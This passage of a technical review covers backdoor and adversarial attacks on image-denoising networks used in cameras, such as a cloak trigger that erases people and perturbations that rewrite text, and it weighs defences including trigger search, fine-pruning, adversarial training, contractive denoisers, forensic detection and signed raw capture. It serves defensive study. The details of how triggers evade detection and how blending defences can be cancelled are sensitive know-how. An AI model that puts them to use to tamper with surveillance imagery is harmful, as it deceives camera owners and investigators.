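| 1 | 0.828 | 0.844 | 82.3% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 0.639 | 0.714 | 62.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 0.462 | 0.540 | 47.6% | 23.7% |

Only about a quarter of these pictures fooled EfficientNet, so replacing the classifier would have prevented many of the errors. Pasadena also requires more of the device than a backdoor does, because it uses a classifier's gradients to compute new weights for each picture. The attacker must therefore control the software that runs the denoiser. The super-resolution attack described earlier avoids this by training the misleading behaviour into the network's parameters.

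## Can altered networks and altered pictures be detected, and what prevents the attacks?

None of the defences below stops every attack described so far. The available defences depend on what the defender can access. A camera maker has the network's parameters and can inspect or retrain it, while a camera's owner usually has only the finished pictures. Comparing a finished picture with the network's input looks more promising than examining either alone, but cameras normally discard that input.

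### Searching a network for its trigger

A restoration network has no classes to search one by one, so Zhu and colleagues search for the behaviour that their own attack creates. They look for a patch p that the network replaces with background, by choosing p to minimise the average of

|f((1 − m) · y + m · p) − x| · m

over a small set of trusted pictures. Here m is a mask that places the patch at a random position. Planting the backdoor meant adjusting the network to fit a pattern. The search leaves the network as it is and adjusts the pattern.

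The search can tell an untampered denoiser from one with the cloak backdoor because the untampered one returns roughly the patch it receives, and one fixed patch cannot match a different background in every picture. If the backgrounds vary around their average by 60 grey levels, the error for any fixed patch is at least about 60. A network with the backdoor builds its fill from the area around the patch in each picture, and in the earlier tests those fills were off by only about 20 levels.

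Zhu and colleagues ran the search on about 100 pictures, starting from a patch of random values 100 pixels wide. With U-Net, the search exposed both the cloak and the stop-sign patch, whether or not the attacker had used the extra loss terms. The final loss was clearly lower than for an untampered U-Net. The pattern recovered for the cloak resembled the real fabric, so a guard would know what to look for.

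With Restormer, the search failed for the stop-sign patch when the attacker had used all the loss terms. When the attacker had used only the L1 loss, the search found the trigger, but the search's loss dropped abruptly, so a developer who stopped before the drop would have judged the network clean. Zhu and colleagues describe the search as effective against all their variants, but that overstates how well it worked on Restormer.

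The drop may be abrupt because the search has little to guide it until it finds a pattern close to the trigger. The patch backdoor removes a patch together with the sign around it. A random pattern resembles neither, so small changes to it would barely affect the loss.

The formula is also designed for backdoors that fill the trigger's area with background. To detect a network that draws a stored stop sign or blurs a face, the developer would have to guess that behaviour and put it into the formula. Zhu and colleagues tested only one untampered network of each design for comparison, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The search also needs the network's gradients, which the owner of a sealed camera doesn't have.

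### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Fine-tuning continues training the network on trusted pictures. Pruning disables parts of the network, usually those least active on ordinary pictures, because the backdoor may depend on them. Fine-pruning combines the two.

Zhu and colleagues tried fine-tuning, alone and after pruning, with 1,000 clean pictures. Fine-tuning alone steadily weakened the backdoor in U-Net over 40 passes through the pictures, but had almost no effect on Restormer. Pruning 90 per cent of one layer and then fine-tuning removed the cloak backdoor from U-Net but not from Restormer, and slightly reduced the quality of U-Net's ordinary output.

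Fine-tuning on trusted pictures is a weak remedy because those pictures contain no cloak, so the loss does not penalise the network for erasing one. The backdoor weakens only if fine-tuning happens to change the parameters it depends on.

The result for Restormer may be due more to where the team pruned than to Restormer being a transformer. They pruned the last convolutional layer of U-Net and one part of the last decoder block of Restormer. The published Restormer has more than 40 blocks, and pruning one leaves any backdoor in the others intact.

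If the trigger search has recovered the pattern, the developer could try a more direct remedy by pasting it into both the noisy and the clean picture of each pair and continuing training, so that erasing the pattern increases the loss. Zhu and colleagues used the same method to make their networks keep stop signs that had no patch, but they do not report trying it as a defence. This remedy would not help with the Restormer whose trigger the search could not find.

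### Training against perturbations

Perturbations call for a different defence, because the network has no planted behaviour to remove. Yan and colleagues proposed hybrid adversarial training, which minimises

(1/(1 + α)) · ‖f(y) − x‖² + (α/(1 + α)) · ‖f(y) − f(y + δ)‖².

The perturbation δ comes from the paper's own attack, ObsAtk, and is recomputed against the network during training. The first term trains the network to denoise as usual, and the second trains it to give nearly the same output with and without the perturbation. The weight α sets the balance between them.

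They compared this with ordinary training and with training on perturbed pictures alone. The table gives the PSNR in decibels of a DnCNN denoiser on 68 greyscale photographs, with a total noise of 15 grey levels:

| Training | Random noise only | With perturbation of 5 levels | With perturbation of 7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.68 | 26.66 | 26.08 |
| Perturbed pictures only | 31.53 | 27.43 | 26.68 |
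| Hybrid | 31.36 | 28.34 | 27.34 |

Under the stronger attack, hybrid training reduced the typical error from about 12.7 grey levels to 11.0. The same network's error on random noise was 6.9 levels, so the defence removes perhaps a third of the error that the attack adds.

Hybrid training also makes denoisers better at removing real noise, which might persuade a manufacturer to use it. On real smartphone noise, a denoiser given ordinary training on only artificial noise scored 27.2 dB. Hybrid training raised this to 33.4 dB, almost as high as the 33.5 dB of a network trained on real noisy photographs.

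Yan and colleagues measured only picture quality, not whether the scene content survived. Better evidence on content comes from Li and colleagues' tests of MIGA, which included a denoiser trained with adversarial frequency mixup (AFM). Ryou and colleagues published this training method in 2024. As its name indicates, it makes difficult training examples by mixing frequency components, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to a picture.

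In the classification tests compared earlier, AFM ended up below an ordinary Restormer (42.99 against 51.54 per cent accuracy). The supplementary results for altered text give it no clear advantage either. Higher scores mean that the output is closer to the attacker's text, and the last column in each pair gives the typical size of the perturbation in grey levels:

| Denoiser | Real scenes, score | Real scenes, perturbation | Pasted characters, score | Pasted characters, perturbation |
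|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.57 | – | 0.15 | – |
| Restormer | 0.77 | 10.0 | 0.69 | 4.2 |
| Xformer | 0.83 | 9.1 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| PromptIR | 0.77 | 11.9 | 0.54 | 7.8 |
| AFM | 0.83 | 10.0 | 0.72 | 4.8 |

The attack changed text through the AFM denoiser about as well as through Xformer, and needed only a slightly larger perturbation. Li and colleagues did not test the same network with and without AFM training, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not prevent the attack.

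Neither training method protects against a backdoor. The perturbations used in hybrid training change ordinary noisy pictures only slightly, so they don't produce a backdoor trigger such as a person in a patterned cloak. A malicious supplier could use hybrid training and still plant a backdoor in the same network.

### Cleaning the input

Another approach is to disturb the perturbation with a filter, and Li and colleagues tested several. Feature squeezing discards small differences, for example by reducing the number of possible colour values. Non-local means, a classical denoiser, replaces each pixel with an average over pixels whose surroundings look similar. DiffPure adds some noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the perturbation as well.

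| Filter | Similarity to altered text | Share of the attack's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | – |
| Feature squeezing | 0.80 | 12% |
| Non-local means | 0.80 | 12% |
| DiffPure | 0.77 | 23% |

The last column is calculated from 0.57, the score without an attack. Even the small reductions may not mean the original words came back, since a filter that makes the false text harder to read also lowers the score. In the published example, "Bookshop" still turned into "Intended" after a stronger version of DiffPure.

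These results are surprising if the perturbation is a delicate pattern that only a neural network responds to, because non-local means averages over many pixels and should destroy such a pattern. The perturbation may partly draw the new letters into the noisy picture, as its size suggested, and a filter that preserves real letters would then preserve the false ones too. Alternatively, the filters may have run after the denoiser had produced a clean picture containing the false text. Li and colleagues do not state the order clearly.

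### Denoisers that limit amplification

Training against known attacks gives no guarantee about new ones. Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, set out to build a denoiser D with a mathematical limit on its sensitivity:

‖D(a) − D(b)‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖ for any two inputs a and b.

In the strict sense, a contractive network makes the difference between any two outputs at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of the difference between their inputs. With either version, a change to the input never causes a larger change in the output, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

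Their network has 30 layers, and each layer works in steps:

1. It mixes the current estimate u with the noisy picture y, as (1 − α)u + αy.
2. It splits the result into coarse structure and fine detail with a wavelet transform. It then shrinks each detail value towards zero by a learned threshold, and sets values smaller than the threshold to zero.
3. It applies a convolution, divided by the largest factor by which that convolution can enlarge any picture, and rescales the result within a limit that depends on α.

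The limit reduces quality somewhat. For colour photographs with noise of 25 grey levels, the network reached 29.78 dB and Restormer 30.90 dB when Shukla and Nair trained both on the same small collection, a difference of about one grey level in typical error. Earlier denoisers with a comparable guarantee reached only about 27.5 dB. The new network has 365,000 parameters, compared with Restormer's 26 million. It takes 176 milliseconds to process a picture of 481 by 321 pixels, while Restormer takes 502 and DnCNN takes 5. Video at 25 frames per second allows only 40 milliseconds per frame.

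The proof shows that a layer's output changes less than u does if y stays fixed. But y is the noisy picture, so a perturbation changes y too. If α is 0.5 and a picture is so smooth that the thresholds have no effect, the first layer can almost double any difference between two inputs, because u and y are the same picture there, so mixing them does nothing to offset the rescaling. If the noisy picture enters every layer as y, as the formulas suggest, the published propositions do not establish the limit for the whole denoiser.

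Even if the limit holds, it applies to the total change, not to each pixel. Measured this way, a change of 3 levels at every pixel of a 512-by-512 picture is as large as a change of 51 levels at every pixel of a 30-by-30 area. Shukla and Nair's network processes overlapping 64-by-64 patches, which reduces the 51 levels to about 6. The limit would therefore rule out results like the one for Restormer under MIGA, where a typical change of 3 levels in the input changed the output by at least 12.

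The inequality does not rule out erasure, because it sets no minimum for the left side. Let a be a scene with a person and b the same scene without one. If D returns the empty scene for both, the left side is zero and the condition holds. A network that returns the same grey picture for every input also satisfies it. Yan and colleagues similarly note that training with their own method may produce a network whose output is constant if α is very large.

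Adding a minimum would not solve the problem in general, because a denoiser has to return nearly the same output for two noisy pictures of the same scene. The rule would need to distinguish differences in noise from differences in content, which is the problem denoising is meant to solve. The thresholds in Shukla and Nair's network delete fine detail that is too faint, whether it comes from noise or a distant wire.

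A contractive network could probably still contain the cloak backdoor. A person in the cloak and the same person in an ordinary coat differ over the whole figure, so the inequality allows the two outputs to differ over the whole figure as well. The stop-sign patch is more constrained. Suppose the patch covers a share q of the sign and changes each pixel there by p levels, while the sign differs from the scenery behind it by s levels. Removing the whole sign requires

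s ≤ p · √q.

The patches in Zhu and colleagues' tests covered 0.6 to 10 per cent of the sign, and p cannot exceed 255. A contractive network could therefore remove a sign completely only if s were below about 20 levels when the patch covered 0.6 per cent of the sign, or below about 81 when it covered 10 per cent. Most signs stand out by more than 20 levels.

This is inferred from the inequality rather than from experiments. Shukla and Nair tested noise, blur and low resolution, and showed examples in which mild JPEG compression harmed Restormer more than their network, but their main experiments include no attack on content. A buyer could calculate such a limit from the network's parameters without trusting the supplier, which would be a practical advantage over ordinary quality tests. If the attacker does not choose the architecture, as Zhu and colleagues assume, a camera maker could insist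 on a contractive one.

### Looking for traces in the finished picture

A camera's owner, who has only the output, can try forgery detection. Zhu and colleagues tested IID-Net, a network trained to find inpainted areas, and ManTraNet, which looks for many kinds of manipulation. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random altered sample higher than a random unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

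| Detector | Backdoored U-Net | Backdoored Restormer |
|---|---|---|
| IID-Net | 0.5 or below | 0.5 or below |
| ManTraNet | 0.88 | 0.70 |

IID-Net did no better than chance, although the attack is a form of inpainting. A likely reason is that many forgeries are made by editing a finished photograph, so the edited area has different noise or processing traces from the rest. In this attack, one network produces the whole picture in a single pass, so the fill and its surroundings share the same traces. Zhu and colleagues attribute ManTraNet's lower score on Restormer to Restormer's more realistic fills.

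A detector with an AUC of 0.88 is less useful for surveillance than that figure suggests. Even a much better detector, which caught 90 per cent of altered frames and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary ones, would raise about 860 false alarms a day on a camera that stores one frame per second. If an intruder crossed the view in 20 seconds and all 20 frames were altered, the detector would correctly flag about 18 of them.

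Both detectors are several years older than the attack, so these scores do not show how newer detectors would perform. Zhu and colleagues suggest training specialised detectors on this kind of fill. A detector trained on pictures from known backdoored networks might do much better, but it could also learn patterns specific to those networks and miss pictures altered by others.

They also propose checking for physical inconsistencies, such as shadows and reflections that the cloak leaves behind. Forensic analysts already compare shadows with the objects that should cast them. But shadows are faint under an overcast sky, and at night many security cameras light the scene with infrared lamps beside the lens, so a person's shadow falls mostly behind them and out of view.

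A fixed camera's owner can also check new frames against thousands of earlier ones that show the true background, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this. In the walking test, the areas filled in by the two networks trained with all the loss terms differed from a picture of the empty scene by about 33 grey levels, while ordinary denoising leaves an error of about 6. A simple motion detector that compares each frame with a stored background might therefore pick up a moving, person-sized area of slightly wrong scenery.

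Part of the 33 levels may come from changes in the light between the two recordings. Moving branches and cars would also set off the detector, so many systems only raise an alarm when a person detector also detects someone. This would suppress the alarm that matters here. The owner would have to investigate movement that has no visible cause.

### Comparing the picture with the network's input

A camera maker can do more, because the unrestored picture exists inside the camera for a moment. Subtracting the output from the input gives

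r = y − f(y).

If the denoiser works properly, r is mostly noise, so it averages to about zero over any small area and shows no recognisable shapes. If the network has erased a person, r also contains the difference between that person and the invented background.

For the cloak, this difference is very large. In the walking test, the visible cloak differed from the true background by about 125 grey levels, five times the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the noise to about 2.5 levels, so even a uniform difference of 10 levels would stand out. A program could find the figure by subtraction and averaging alone, without any information about the trigger.

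Zhu and colleagues do not report testing this comparison, so estimates of how well it works rest on calculation alone. Real denoisers remove some hair, foliage and fabric texture along with the noise, which leaves faint shapes in r even without an attack, and the alarm threshold would have to allow for these shapes.

The method fails when the altered content is fainter than the noise. In the earlier example of a 100-pixel patch with two possible versions, A and B, an attacker moved the input 6 levels from A towards B, and an ideal denoiser returned a patch 8.3 levels from A. The average of r is 2.3 levels, which is less than the typical chance error of 2.5. If the attacker moves the input the full 10 levels, the input matches B exactly and r looks normal, because the comparison can reveal only changes made by the network, not changes made to the input beforehand.

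High-contrast text falls between these cases. If the original letters are 100 levels darker than their background and the perturbation supplies half of the change, the network has to supply the other 50 levels. That difference should be visible when averaged along the strokes of a letter. If the perturbation draws most of the new text, much less will remain in r.

Other restoration tasks make the comparison harder. The difference r between the network's input and output contains the rain after rain removal and the haze after haze removal. When the network converts raw readings into a finished picture, its input and output are in different formats, so the camera must apply a simple conventional conversion before comparing them. The comparison program must also come from someone other than the network's supplier, who could otherwise disable it.

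The same subtraction would expose a cloaked person in poisoned training pairs, but it does not protect against a supplier who runs the whole training process.

A person detector could also check the input, since the cloak alone doesn't hide anyone. Heavy noise might make the detector less reliable, but detecting people in the input and none in the output would be good reason for the camera to raise an alarm.

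### Blending the input back in

Zhu and colleagues discuss a simpler use of the input, which is to superimpose it faintly on the output:

picture = (1 − a) · f(y) + a · y.

An erased person then reappears as a ghost. With a = 0.2, someone who differed from the background by 100 levels returns with a difference of 20. The noise also returns, which lowers PSNR from 31.8 to about 29.9 dB for an ideal denoiser at the standard noise level. Setting a to 0.1 lowers PSNR by only about 0.6 dB, but the person then differs from the background by 10 levels, which a viewer could easily overlook.

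Zhu and colleagues list three drawbacks of the blending: it reduces quality, the input and output may have different formats, and an attacker who knows about it can train the network to cancel it. For example, if the background is 100, the cloak is 200 and a is 0.2, a network that outputs 75 produces a blended value of 0.8 · 75 + 0.2 · 200 = 100, and the ghost disappears.

That cancellation works only for the value of a that the attacker expected. If a camera maker chose a after receiving the network, or varied it from frame to frame, some of the ghost would return. Zhu and colleagues did not test this. Varying a between frames would also make the layer of noise flicker, which would annoy viewers. Storing the input separately would avoid the problem.

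### Keeping and signing the evidence

Storing every raw frame at full size takes a lot of space, but a much smaller record might reveal an erased person. If the camera averages the unrestored picture over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, the data shrink by a factor of 64 and noise of 25 levels falls to about 3. Averaging would make a figure 60 pixels wide and 170 high about 7 by 21 pixels, too coarse to identify anyone but probably enough to show that someone was there. The averaged picture would be little help in checking a distant licence plate.

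Masud and colleagues, who collected the altered plates and words described earlier, propose a way to recover a photograph as it was before AI enhancement. For each photograph, the camera fits a small network that converts the enhanced version back into the unenhanced one, and stores the network with the file. The method is meant to let owners check for content that an uncompromised camera added by mistake.

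Whether recovery works against a deliberate attack depends on which version of the picture the camera uses as its reference. If a compromised denoiser removes a person before the enhancement step, the recovered picture will not show that person either. The reference would have to be taken before the first neural network processes the picture, and the supplier of that network should not control the recovery software.

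Signed capture has a similar limit. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera that follows it computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short value that changes if the file changes, and uses a secret key to sign the hash and information about the picture's origin. Anyone can later check whether the file has changed since the camera signed it.

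For an ordinary photograph or video, that file is the finished picture, so the signature comes after the ISP. The signature can reveal later edits to the file, but not that a network removed a person from the picture before the camera signed it. The false picture then carries a valid signature, which may make people trust it more.

A camera could also sign the raw readings before any neural network processes them. It would have to keep the readings, or at least a reduced copy like the one above, because nobody can recover what the sensor recorded from a hash alone. If the camera signed what it kept along with the finished picture, an investigator could compare the two and know that neither had changed since the camera signed them.
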